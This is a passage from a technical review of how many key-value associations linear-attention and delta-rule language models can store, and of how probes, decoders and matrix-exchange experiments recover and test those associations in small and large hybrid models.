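Decay can reduce the number of recoverable items well below the matrix's capacity. Suppose an additive matrix with random keys shrinks by 1% at every token. The interference energy then levels off at about 50/128 ≈ 0.39, while each item's signal keeps shrinking and falls below the interference after about 47 tokens. With a fixed decay rate, a larger matrix helps only by lowering the interference, since old items fade just as quickly. In Qiao's simulations with decay, the number of identifiable items grew only as d_k to the power 0.79.

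The exponent for the delta rule was 1.48, between those for decay and the additive rule. If the keys are random, each later delta-rule write multiplies an item's remaining signal by 1 − β/d_k on average. With β = 1 and d_k = 128, about 37% of the signal remains after 128 writes and 0.03% after 1,024. The best possible matrix could hold 1,024 items, but a head that wrote them all at full strength with random keys would lose most of the early ones. A delta-rule model can avoid this by writing more weakly, skipping unimportant tokens or learning keys that overlap less.

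### What trained models retrieved

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured how many key-value pairs models can learn to retrieve. Each text listed random pairs of key and value tokens and later repeated the keys, and the model had to give the matching values. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. In the standard setup, a layer had four heads, each with a 16 × 16 matrix, for a total of 1,024 entries.

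As the texts included more pairs, the number of correct answers leveled off at about 32, or one for every 32 entries in the layer's matrices. The ratio was similar for layers with 256 and 4,096 entries. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, it was one correct answer for every 36 entries. Lindqvist and Orvieto write these results as S/32 and S/36, where S is the total number of entries in a layer's matrices, not the matrix itself.

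A theory of recall in Mamba, a related recurrent model, explains why the larger vocabulary lowers the count only slightly. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) shows that the number of entries needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Going from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens multiplies the logarithm by 15/13, which predicts about 37 entries per pair instead of 32.

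Their result holds with high probability for random arrangements, in which contributions from different items partly cancel. Their construction needs a number of entries that grows with the square of the number of pairs to guarantee recall for every possible set of pairs. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an average capacity applies to a particular text.

Lindqvist and Orvieto used the ratio of 36 entries per pair to predict how many pairs one layer of a 340-million-parameter language model could retrieve. The layer has eight heads with 128 × 128 matrices, or 131,072 entries in total, which gives about 3,600 pairs. They then trained single layers of this size on texts of about 16,000 tokens with 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of them and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

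DeltaNet's total is 27 times the length of a key. This is consistent with the limit of 128 reconstructed values per head because the layer had eight heads and the model only had to choose the right token from its vocabulary, rather than reproduce the value vectors.

Recovery is somewhat less accurate than random keys would allow. Suppose all eight heads store all 4,096 pairs under independent random keys and values, and the auditor adds up each candidate's scores across the heads. With 16,000 candidates, a normal approximation gives about 95% correct answers, compared with 84% for DeltaNet and 74% for linear attention.

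In the same calculation, a single head would identify the right value only about 3% of the time. Adding up the heads' scores makes each item's signal eight times as strong but the interference only √8 times as strong. An auditor who tests heads one at a time could therefore miss thousands of pairs that the layer can retrieve.

The ratio of signal to interference would be the same if each head stored a different eighth of the pairs and the auditor knew which head to read. This may be why the total number of matrix entries matters more than how a layer divides them among heads. Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the number of heads from 1 to 16 and the key length from a quarter to four times the value length, and the number of retrieved pairs usually changed little. In a grid of small models, Qiao also found that retrieval error depended mainly on the total number of entries. Eight heads reduced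 the error from 0.403 to 0.246. If the heads had been redundant copies that failed independently, the error would have fallen below 0.001.

### Why real keys behave differently from random ones

Keys that share a common direction interfere far more than random keys do. If 16 keys with 128 entries each overlap by 0.3 on average, the interference energy is about 1.4 instead of 0.12, which is more than 128 random keys would produce. But much of this interference is the same in every read, so the auditor can reduce it substantially by subtracting the average of all the reads.

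The best possible matrix is less sensitive to such correlations. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that if an invertible linear transformation turns random keys into correlated ones, a suitable matrix can undo the transformation, so the threshold for identification stays the same. The additive rule doesn't make this adjustment, so poor reads from an additive matrix may reflect how the model wrote the items rather than a lack of capacity.

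A text of 1,000 tokens may store far fewer than 1,000 distinct associations in the matrix, because tokens repeat. Under the additive rule, a pair stored twice has twice the signal of a pair stored once, but adds four times as much interference energy to other reads. Under the delta rule with β = 1, writing the same pair twice in a row has the same effect as writing it once.

Training can also make keys overlap less than random ones, but more than d_k keys can't all be orthogonal. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (Ghriss and Chakraborty, 2026) applies the Welch bound, a lower limit on the overlap among unit vectors, to this case. The bound implies that for N > d_k keys with random values, the interference energy averaged over all items is at least N/d_k − 1.

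For 1,024 keys with 128 entries each, the minimum average interference is 7, compared with 7.99 for random keys. Well-chosen keys can therefore make a decisive difference below 128 items, but they reduce average interference by only about 12% at 1,024. They can still prevent the worst collisions at that size. Random keys would include a pair with an overlap of about 0.4, while the bound allows the largest overlap to be as low as 0.08, though a set of keys that achieves this may not exist.

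Some models lose capacity because their gates erase part of the matrix. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, again with eight 128 × 128 heads. Linear attention copied 91.4% correctly and KDA only 48.5%. In the KDA layer, about 44% of the key channels lost more than half their contents at every token, leaving about 72 of 128 channels per head (56%) for long-term storage. KDA copied 53% as many tokens as linear attention. A layer with channel-wise decay but no delta rule could use 70% of its channels and copied 73% as many tokens as linear attention. These figures come from one training run per model, but they suggest that an auditor estimating a head's capacity should count only the channels that retain their contents.

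How much a layer can recall also depends on the content. In another of Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, small single-layer models copied ordinary text more accurately than random tokens. Skill at guessing the next word doesn't explain the difference. Without an earlier copy to draw on, the text-copying models predicted only 8.1% and 11.9% of tokens correctly at the two sizes tested, compared with 21.4% and 25.7% for models trained specifically on language. Counts measured with random tokens may therefore understate how much ordinary text a layer can hold.

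A language model may also never learn to use the space it has. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a 340-million-parameter DeltaNet a passage of 4,096 tokens followed by a copy, and measured how well it predicted each token of the copy from the tokens before it. Accuracy was close to the 50% that the model reached without seeing the passage first. After training on copying, the same architecture reached 99.8%, though it became much worse at predicting text it hadn't seen. If a read from an ordinary language model fails when the matrix holds far fewer associations than the limits in this section allow, the model may not have stored the item in a retrievable form.

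## What have queries and probes recovered from trained models?

Experiments on whether trained models store items in a readable form have mostly used small models that learned to recall random pairs, and the results are mixed. In one study, a decoder recovered about half of the values from models that could answer hardly any questions. In another, the model answered almost every question correctly, but probes could barely read the values from its matrices.

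### How to make a candidate key

Each head computes its own key for a token, so one token in Kimi K3 has 6,624 keys, and each depends on the surrounding text as well as on the word. *Muir* (Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer, 2026) describes how current delta-rule models compute these keys. The layer multiplies the token's hidden state by W_K, and a short convolution blends each channel of the result with the same channel at the preceding tokens. The SiLU function then leaves large positive entries almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones close to zero. The layer then splits the vector among the heads and scales each head's part to length 1. The typical DeltaNet layer in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* follows the same order. The auditor has to record the key after the scaling step.

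The steps after multiplication by W_K can change a key substantially. Suppose a head has two key channels, and its convolution takes the first channel from the previous token and the second from the current one. The head then applies SiLU and scales the result to unit length. In the text "mango wood", multiplying by W_K gives (2, 1) for "mango" and (−1, 0.5) for "wood". If the token before "mango" has a 0 in its first channel, the key at "mango" is (0, 1). If it has a 1 there instead, the key is (0.71, 0.71). At "wood", the convolution produces (2, 0.5), and the key is (0.98, 0.17).

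The model writes the value for "wood" at the token "wood", so (0.98, 0.17) is the key that links the two words. If an auditor recorded the key at "mango" instead, its overlap with the linking key would be 0.17 in the first context and 0.82 in the second.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, measured how much small models gain from this blending. With 32 pairs to recall and a memory of 1,024 numbers, a gated delta-rule model answered 98.3% of queries with the convolution and 51.8% without it. A better learning rate raised the scores to 99.9% with the convolution and 87.0% without it, so part of the original gap came from the training settings.

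An auditor should therefore run the whole suspected phrase through the model, record the key at every token, and query the memory matrix with each key. In higher layers, repeating this in several plausible contexts helps. If the keys for the same phrase differ greatly between contexts, a weak response is little evidence that the matrix doesn't store the association.

*Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains that Qwen3.5 stores the projected features of the latest tokens, in order, in a convolution buffer separate from the matrix. If the auditor continues from a saved state, these features blend into the first few new keys and queries. With a four-token window, three neutral tokens at the start keep the old features from blending directly into the keys that follow.

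Gangavarapu and colleagues also point out that SiLU and scaling to length 1 concentrate most of a key in a few channels. Because SiLU suppresses negative entries, unrelated keys probably overlap more than random directions would, so a wrong candidate can produce a sizeable response.

What a query recovers depends on the head as well as the key. *GateSight* (2026) recorded the gates of Qwen3.8-27B on 2,428 documents and estimated each head's half-life, the number of tokens after which decay alone halves the stored content. The half-lives differed by several orders of magnitude, and nearly the same heads had the longest half-lives in every document. An auditor can therefore measure the half-lives once, on any ordinary text, and query those heads first. In a head with a half-life of ten tokens, even the exact key would return only about a millionth of an item written 200 tokens earlier.

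### Controls for queries and probes

A decoder can output the right value without reading it from the matrix, for example by favoring common values. Its accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with controls.

The simplest precaution is to fit the decoder on some sequences and score it on others with new random pairings, so that memorized pairs don't help. Tuning a decoder setting, such as the strength of a ridge penalty, requires a third set of sequences. Otherwise the final score is slightly too favorable.

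A wrong-key control reads the same matrix with a different item's key. If the decoder still outputs the original value about as often, it must be using information common to all reads of that matrix, such as which values occurred in the text. A shuffled-label control refits the decoder after randomly reassigning the correct answers. Its score shows what the decoder achieves with no real link between reads and values, for instance by always predicting the average value.

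Researchers can also keep the key and swap the matrices between examples, as Nti did in *Protected QL-Memory* with a small document classifier that has a matrix memory. Accuracy on a test of stored associations fell by 86.3 to 86.9 percentage points, so the readout had depended on the right matrix. The same swap barely changed how well the model classified ordinary documents.

Boesch and Wee use a rebinding control for tests that score the model's own answers. They reassign the values among the keys in a sequence, run the trained model on the new sequence, and count how often it still gives the old value. A model that looks up the pairs should give the old value no more often than chance. They also show that the chance rate depends on which values the model is assumed to guess from. In their task, guessing among all 26 possible values succeeds 3.8% of the time, but naming a random value from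 the current list succeeds about 6.8% of the time without linking any value to its key.

### Values in models that fail to answer

Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, applied some of these controls to models that had not learned their task. Each 512-token sequence contained pairs of key and value tokens, and 80% of its tokens were noise. When a key appeared again as a query, the model had to give its value.

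The models were mLSTMs with one block, four heads and about 78,000 parameters. An mLSTM writes by the additive rule, and gates set the weight of each write. Like early linear transformers, it divides each read by a number that depends on the query and a running sum of keys.

The study's main subject is a change to the read that Tambde had proposed in June 2026. Before each read, the model orthogonalizes a copy of its matrix, which means that it keeps the singular vectors but makes the singular values nearly equal. In the two-item example, setting both singular values to 1 gives

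[[0.95, −0.32], [0.32, 0.95]]

A read with k1 then returns (0.95, 0.32) instead of (1, 0.6), and a read with k2 returns (0.32, 0.95). The interference falls from 60% to 33% of the signal. The calculation doesn't need any keys, and the models approximate it with five steps of Newton–Schulz iteration.

Accuracy usually stayed at about 3% for hundreds or thousands of training steps and then, in some runs, rose sharply to 90% or more. Within 2,000 steps, 3 of 16 runs succeeded with the ordinary read and 9 of 16 with the orthogonalized read. But when the learning rate fell more slowly, 11 of 16 runs with the ordinary read succeeded in the same number of steps, so many of the failed models might have learned the task with a different training schedule.

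The orthogonalized read helped models learn but couldn't repair failed ones. When Aquino-Michaels added it to 12 failed models after training, all stayed at chance. Successful models could mostly work without it eventually. When it was gradually phased out during training, 12 of 16 runs ended as ordinary mLSTMs with accuracies between 95.4% and 99.8%.

Changing the write instead of the read had no comparable benefit. With delta-rule writes, the matrix used more directions early in training (an effective rank of 9.9 instead of 2.6), but the model was no more likely to learn to retrieve the values, and only 2 of 16 runs succeeded. Training with a least-squares read, like the one in the Mesa layer, succeeded in 5 of 8 runs.

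To find out what the failed models had stored, Aquino-Michaels recorded the key the model used to write each pair. At query time, Aquino-Michaels read the matrix with the recorded key and used a linear decoder, trained by ridge regression, to predict the value token from the result. Unlike the ridge correction described earlier, which calculates values from a full set of keys, this method leaves interference in the result, and the decoder learns from many examples how to interpret it.

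The table gives the results on sequences the decoder had not been trained on. The wrong key came from another pair in the same sequence.

| Models | Number | Answered correctly | Decoded with the stored key | Decoded with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, ordinary read | 13 | About 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| Failed, orthogonalized read | 7 | About 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| Successful, ordinary read | 3 | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
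| Successful, orthogonalized read | 9 | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

Aquino-Michaels concludes that the failed models stored many of the associations but had not learned to read them. This would explain why neither better-conditioned writes nor a better read added after training helped, since the models' queries still didn't select the right item.

The decoder can also miss stored information. The three successful models with an ordinary read answered 93.3% of queries, about five percentage points more than the decoder recovered. The values must have been available to the model in those cases, so 52.3% isn't an upper limit on what the failed models stored.

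### Which key worked, and what it may have given away

Decoding succeeded only with the key recorded at the value's position, where the convolution had already mixed the key token with the value token. This agrees with the "mango wood" example. But someone auditing an unknown text would have to guess the value first, because computing such a key requires running the model on both words. The auditor can therefore use the query only to test a suspected pair, not to look up an unknown value.

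It also leaves some doubt about the 52.3%. Since the key contains information about the value token, the decoder may have recovered part of the answer from the key instead of the stored association. For example, if two pairs share a value, their keys are likely to overlap, and a read with one key would return the other pair's value. The wrong-key control can't rule this out, because a wrong key carries information about a different value. A better test would keep the correct key but read another sequence's matrix, as in Nti's experiment. Any accuracy that remained could not have come from the original association.

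Aquino-Michaels replaced the model's own query with the stored key in successful models, and their accuracy fell from 93–97% to 19–40%. The learned queries in these models were therefore not interchangeable with the stored keys. Because the substitution harms models that work, it can't show whether a failed model would answer correctly if given the right query. Training may have turned the queries away from the stored keys to reduce interference, as mentioned earlier, but the experiment doesn't show which property of the learned queries mattered.

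### Near-perfect answers but weak probes

In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) studied a variant of DeltaNet with two blocks, about 14 million parameters and one 64 × 64 matrix per block. Each sequence arranged 32 random words in a cycle and stated which word followed which, using seven tokens per pair. The model had learned to read these pairs and then answer a question about which word followed a given one.

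Each of its keys was a blend of the ordinary learned key, with a weight of 0.42, and a fixed random vector assigned to the token, with a weight of 0.58. The layer then scaled the blend to length 1. If the two parts are orthogonal and equally long before weighting, the scaled blend has an inner product of 0.81 with the fixed vector. An auditor with the table of fixed vectors would therefore know much of each key without knowing the context, which isn't true of ordinary models.

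Across three training runs, the model chose the correct word from the 32 in the sequence 99.95% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random guessing. It remained at least 99.8% accurate when filler extended the text to 1,798 tokens. The filler contained no new pairs, so this result shows that the model could retain pairs over longer text, but not that it could resist interference from new ones. Larson also trained ordinary transformers on the task, but none learned it, so the results can't be used to compare the two kinds of memory.

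To find out where the pairs were stored, Larson set one matrix to zero after the model had read all the pairs and before the question. Zeroing the first block's matrix reduced accuracy to 3.39%, 0.12% and 0.02% in the three runs, while zeroing the second block's matrix left it between 99.5% and 99.95%.

Two of the scores after zeroing are far below the 3.1% expected from random guessing. With 4,096 questions, 0.02% is a single correct answer, whereas guessing would give about 128, so the model must have made systematic errors. It may have repeated the word named in the question, which was never correct because no word followed itself in the cycle. An auditor who removes a matrix should therefore look at the new answers as well as the drop in accuracy.

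Larson then trained linear probes to reconstruct the correct value's vector from different parts of the model. A reconstruction passed if its cosine similarity with the correct vector (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1) was above 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 26 degrees.

| What the probe received | Mean cosine | Mean cosine, shuffled control | Above 0.9 |
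|---|---|---|---|
| Read of the first matrix | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0% |
| Read of the second matrix, query from the question's word vectors | 0.165 | 0.105 | 0% |
| Read of the second matrix, the model's actual query | 0.167 | 0.104 | 0% |
| Hidden state just before the output | 0.894 | 0.094 | 67.4% |

The probe's result on the first matrix, which was essential to the model, was almost indistinguishable from the control. Its score on the second matrix was slightly higher, even though the model hardly needed that matrix. Ranking the matrices by probe score would therefore have put the less important one first in this experiment.

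The 0.9 threshold may have been impossible to reach from a single read. A read of a 64 × 64 matrix contains only 64 numbers, while the model's hidden state has 256. If the target vectors have 256 entries and are spread evenly over those dimensions, even the best linear probe could reach a cosine of only about 0.5. This limit wouldn't explain scores as low as 0.12, but it makes the fact that no read passed less informative.

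The probe results also come from one separately trained model, and Larson chose the ridge penalty using the same questions used for the final scores. That choice would normally inflate the scores, so it can't explain the weak reads. Larson notes that other linear readouts might still succeed, and that the failure doesn't show that the model stored the pairs in a nonlinear form.

### Comparing the two studies

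The two studies differ in almost every part of their design, so their results may not conflict, even though one decoder succeeded on models that couldn't answer and the other failed on a model that could.

| | Aquino-Michaels | Larson |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One-block mLSTM, about 78,000 parameters | Two-block DeltaNet variant, about 14 million parameters |
| Write rule | Additive, with gates | Delta rule |
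| Vector used to read | Stored key from the value's position | Query computed from the question |
| Target | The value token | The value vector |
| Criterion | Correct token | Cosine similarity |
| Main control | Key of another pair | Shuffled fit |
| Models decoded | 32 | 1 |

The published results don't show which of these differences matters. Choosing a token is easier than reconstructing its vector, and a stored key, unlike a query, may reveal part of the answer. Either could contribute to the gap, as could differences between the models. A useful next experiment would apply both decoders to both models and score the results in the same way.

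Neither study establishes how well the same methods would work on a large pretrained model. A one-block mLSTM has only first-layer keys, which the correct phrase reproduces exactly, but in most layers of a large model an auditor can only approximate the keys. Both studies also used single tokens as keys and values, and had a list of every correct pair when training the decoder. Ordinary text doesn't come with such a list, and a value vector in an upper layer may not correspond to any one word.

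### Matrices in large pretrained models

No published study appears to have recovered a list of key-value pairs from the Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention matrices of a large pretrained model. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) and *The Key Handoff* (2026), exchanging memory contents between prompts changed hybrid models' answers, which is causal evidence that these memories carry usable information. Other researchers have examined the matrices directly without decoding individual pairs.

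Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, found that most of the content of these matrices depends little on the input text. They analyzed all 1,728 Gated DeltaNet heads of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next after prompts of 3,584 tokens. In the median head, the leading SVD term accounted for 85% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Its value direction was nearly the same for unrelated prompts and even for random tokens.

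The cause is that a head's values resemble one another. If every value contains the same average vector v̄, each write adds to a term v̄ aᵀ in the matrix, where a is a weighted combination of keys. Ma and colleagues call this term the state sink. When they replaced each head's sink with its average over other prompts, the prediction loss rose by only 0.002 nats per token. Removing the sink raised the loss by 0.073, so prediction depends on the sink even though the sink holds little information about the prompt.

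Removing the sink before comparing reads makes it easier for an auditor to tell them apart. Suppose the values in the two-item example were (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose average is (3, 0). Plain reads with k1 and k2 would return (4.8, 0.4) and (4.8, −0.4), which are only about 10 degrees apart. Removing the shared part leaves (0, 0.4) and (0, −0.4), which point in opposite directions. The auditor can estimate v̄ by running the model on other text, so this step doesn't require the stored keys.

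The sink also affects the interpretation of effective rank. If one term accounts for 85% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, the stable rank is only about 1.2, whatever else the matrix contains. After removing the sink from each head, Ma and colleagues needed a median of six directions to account for 90% of the remaining sum. A very low stable rank may therefore reflect the head's average value more than the amount of text it has stored.

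The remaining content is mostly recent. Based on the average decay rate, stored content in the median head shrinks to about 37% of its size in 17 tokens. In 28% of heads this takes more than 100 tokens, so those heads are better places to look for older associations. Kimi-Linear and GLM-5.3-Flash, the two models with Kimi Delta Attention, had weaker sinks in most heads. In the median head, the sink accounted for 34% and 24% of the squared entries, respectively, though it still dominated the heads with the largest matrices.

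*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) comes closest to decoding stored content. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each input as a combination of a few of them. Each pattern is an outer product, the same form as a single write. Young trained these dictionaries on the memory matrices of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Gated DeltaNet hybrid, as it processed 5,000 passages of web text.

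Some of the patterns occurred in recognizable situations. One appeared at punctuation next to list numbers, and another at parts of names the text had just introduced. To test whether the patterns resembled real writes, Young replaced single writes with the best-matching pattern. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, this changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did. However, deletion is a fairly easy standard to beat, and the replacement still changed the predictions noticeably.

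When Young repeated the training from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the individual patterns matched closely, so the patterns are also not a stable inventory of what a matrix contains. Their typical cosine similarity to the model's own writes fell from 0.26 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.15 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion. In the head that Young tested at 4 billion parameters, replacement worked no better than chance. An auditor might learn from such a pattern that the text had introduced a name, but not which name or what the model had stored under it.

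Stored items are much easier to read from memories that keep them separate. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a memory that has separate slots and changes as the model reads. For each slot the model retrieved, the paper's analysis could show the key token, the token stored as the value, and the surrounding text. When the model had to repeat a six-digit number hidden in a long text, most retrieved slots contained the correct next token.

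## Does the model use the associations that a reader finds?

A fact that an auditor can decode from a memory matrix may have no effect on the model's output. To test this, researchers replace the matrix with one from a nearly identical prompt in which the fact is different, and check whether the answer changes. In some hybrid models the swap makes the altered fact a more likely answer, but the model usually still gives the answer that its attention layers retrieved from the original text.

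### Why decoding doesn't establish use

In the two-item example, S = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], an auditor who knows both keys can recover v2 exactly. But suppose the model's only later query is (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to k2. The read is (0.8, 0) whatever v2 is, so the model's output doesn't depend on v2, even though the matrix contains it.

Trained models also hold information that they no longer use. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath gave twelve models questions that they could answer only by first working out an intermediate key, such as a name. After the layer that did most to turn the key into an answer, probes could still identify the key from the hidden state in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with a third by chance. But in three hybrids with no attention layers after that point, copying the hidden state into another prompt no longer made the model look up the same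 key in that prompt.

### Zeroing and exchange

The simplest causal test is to set a matrix to zero, as Larson did to show that a small model needed its first matrix but hardly needed its second. Zeroing removes everything in the matrix and gives the later layers an input they never receive in normal operation, so it can do much more damage than losing one fact would.

Kale and colleagues measured this in Nemotron-H-8B, a hybrid from NVIDIA, by replacing the outputs of five recurrent layers at the last token of a prompt. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 50.7% when they used zeros, but only to 67.3% when they used each layer's average output on other prompts. Both replacements remove the information specific to the current prompt, so most of the drop from zeroing evidently came from giving later layers an unusual input rather than from the missing information.

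Exchanging the two values keeps the matrix realistic. Suppose a second prompt contains the same keys and values but pairs v2 with k1 and v1 with k2. Its additive matrix is [[0.6, 0.8], [1, 0]], which has the same singular values as the original. A read with k1 now returns (0.6, 1) instead of (1, 0.6). If the output shifts towards v2 after the exchange, the model's use of the matrix must depend on the pairing.

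The two matrices differ by a single outer product, (v2 − v1)(k1 − k2)ᵀ, so exchanging the values has no effect on a query that overlaps equally with both keys, and little effect if the keys are almost identical. In the higher layers of a real model, changing a fact in the text also changes the hidden states and keys of later tokens, so a matrix from a complete run on the second prompt is more realistic than one edited by hand.

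An exchange can also fail without an error message. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, found that most public implementations of hybrid layers use a restored matrix only when they process new tokens one at a time. If the rest of the prompt arrives as a block, the layers start from an empty matrix. In one model, restoring the matrices had no effect on the output until the researchers fed in the tokens one at a time. An auditor who finds that an exchange has no effect should rule out this mistake first.

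### Altering a fact after the last attention layer

Kale and colleagues looked for a place where a model could retrieve a fact only from its memory matrices. In the hybrids they tested, two to eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. These layers can't read from a cache, so they can add to the hidden state only what they read from their own memories and the short buffers of their convolutions. In six of the seven hybrids, these layers are Mamba-2 layers, which use additive writes with decay.

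Each prompt lists 17 facts and asks a two-hop question, which the model can answer only by combining two of them. In a simplified version, one fact names Alice as the owner of a ball and another places her in the garden. When asked where the ball is, the model has to get from the ball to Alice and from Alice to the garden. The experiment uses three prompts:

| | Test prompt | Control memory | Altered memory |
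|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's place | Garden | Garden | Kitchen |
| Bob's place | Kitchen | Kitchen | Garden |
| Carol's place | Hall | Hall | Hall |
| Question | Where is Alice's ball? | Where is Carol's cup? | Where is Carol's cup? |
| Correct answer | Garden | Hall | Hall |

The real questions don't name the owner. The researchers ran the test prompt twice, and at its final token they replaced the memory matrices of all the layers after the last attention layer. The replacements came from the control prompt in one run and from the altered prompt in the other. Everything else came from the test prompt, including the convolution buffers and the hidden state entering these layers. They compared the model's odds for the three places between the two runs.

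Both memory prompts ask about the cup, so neither had led the model to work out where the ball is. If the layers look up Alice in the new matrices, the kitchen should become more likely, but if they only carry over the memory prompt's own answer, the hall should. Kale and colleagues therefore counted a result as a read only if the kitchen became more likely relative to both the garden and the hall. The table shows the factor by which the altered matrices multiplied the kitchen's odds, averaged over 200 generated stories per model.

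| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Odds against the garden | Odds against the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The odds moved towards the altered fact in all 200 stories in Nemotron-H-8B, and in at least 91% of stories in the other three models that showed an effect. The effect was also specific to the fact being asked about. When the researchers swapped two places that the question wasn't about, the odds in Nemotron-H-8B changed by a factor of only 1.06.

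The layers could have found the fact by its position in the list instead of by Alice's key. To test this, the researchers also moved the facts about the three people to different rows, so that Alice's old row held a different place. The place linked to Alice gained on the place in her old row by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H-8B and 1.4 in Granite-4.0-H-Small. Position itself seems to have contributed little. In Nemotron-H-8B, the place in her old row gained on the original answer by a factor of 1.3, but in the first exchange the hall had gained on the garden by the same factor without moving, probably because the garden was no longer linked to Alice.

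The altered fact rarely became the model's top answer, because the last attention layer had already put the original answer far ahead. If the odds are 50 to 1 for the garden over the kitchen, a shift toward the kitchen by a factor of 2.7 still leaves them at about 19 to 1 for the garden. In Nemotron-H-8B, accuracy on the original questions was only 2.8 percentage points lower with the altered matrices than with the control matrices.

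The researchers also repeated the exchange without the last attention layer's update at the final token. The altered place then replaced the original answer as the first choice in a larger share of stories. The increase was 22 percentage points for Nemotron-H-8B and 11 points for Granite-4.0-H-Small, but only 1.4 points for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and 4.4 points for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. The reads do affect the answer, but in normal operation a stronger source usually outweighs them.

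It is puzzling that Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 show no effect. They have the same kind of memory as the models that do, they answered at least 86% of the questions correctly, and checks confirmed that the new matrices were in place. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 shows the effect even though NVIDIA made it by pruning and distilling the 12B model. The lack of an effect in RecurrentGemma-9B is easier to explain, because its memory is a vector updated entry by entry, with no outer products for a query to address.

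The effect also depends on the kind of fact. When room numbers replaced the places, Nemotron-H-8B answered more questions correctly, but the exchange no longer had a detectable effect. Answer length doesn't explain this, since the exchange changed the odds by only about 1% even for single-token numbers. In Granite-4.0-H-Small, exchanging room numbers still had a weak effect, a factor of about 1.07. Kale and colleagues leave open what makes a value readable for these layers.

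### Recurrent layers that direct attention

An exchange before the last attention layer can change the answer completely by changing what attention looks for. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The model has eight blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. When the researchers cut the model off after successive layers, it did no better than guessing until they kept layer 19, an attention layer.

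They then took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions and ran the model on both up to the second-to-last token. They copied the memory matrices of the three layers just before attention layer 19 from one prompt into the other and let the model process the final token. In 99% of cases, the model answered the question from the prompt that supplied the matrices. Copying the matrices of the first block or of the block one step earlier never changed the answer.

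Both prompts contained the same dictionary and differed only in the question, so the exchange can't show whether the matrices stored the dictionary's pairs. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the final token reads from the matrices which key the question named, and that the attention layer uses this to form its query and find the value in its own cache. To check this, they measured how strongly attention favored the right entry. This preference fell from 5.45 to 1.36 on a logarithmic scale when they computed the query without this block, but only to 4.80 when they instead computed the cache's keys without it.

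Removing the block would have suggested the opposite. With the block's linear-attention outputs set to zero, Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question in the main format correctly, because later attention layers found the entry. But attention layer 19's weight on the right entry fell from 83% to 6%. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less redundancy, removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13%.

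Testing layers one at a time can also miss the effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting the output of any single layer in the block never changed the answer, while transplanting the outputs of all three layers changed it in 99% of cases. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single block was enough, but transplanting the outputs of several blocks together redirected 98% of the answers.

This division of labor doesn't depend on one kind of recurrent layer. Zeng and colleagues replaced two blocks of Mamba-2 layers in a 7B-parameter Granite model with the block from Qwen3.5-9B, using linear maps to translate between the two models' hidden states. The hybrid answered 94% of the questions, while the Granite model answered none when they removed the two blocks without replacing them.

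Kale and colleagues found something similar in four hybrid models. In Nemotron-H-8B, they replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with their outputs on a prompt that led to Bob instead of Alice. The lookup of Alice in the next attention layer fell to about 10% of its normal strength. Replacing the outputs of other nearby recurrent layers left it at 72%.

### When the matrices and the cache disagree

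Afendulev and colleagues tested which information a model uses when its attention cache and recurrent states come from different contexts. They wrote pairs of contexts, each with a different small dictionary and a different instruction about which language to answer in. They then combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent states from the other and asked for a dictionary value. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B always gave the value from the context that supplied the cache, in the language requested by the context that supplied the recurrent states. Kimi Linear, whose recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention, did the same in at least 98% of cases.

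The researchers also tested the models with one of the two sources emptied. With only the recurrent states, none of the nine models retrieved any dictionary values, whereas with only the cache they retrieved 64% to 99%. The models followed the language instruction 41% to 83% of the time with only the recurrent states, but 0% to 25% with only the cache. The researchers point out that emptying one source puts a model in an unusual state, which could explain some of these failures. The mixed contexts are stronger evidence because both sources come from ordinary runs.

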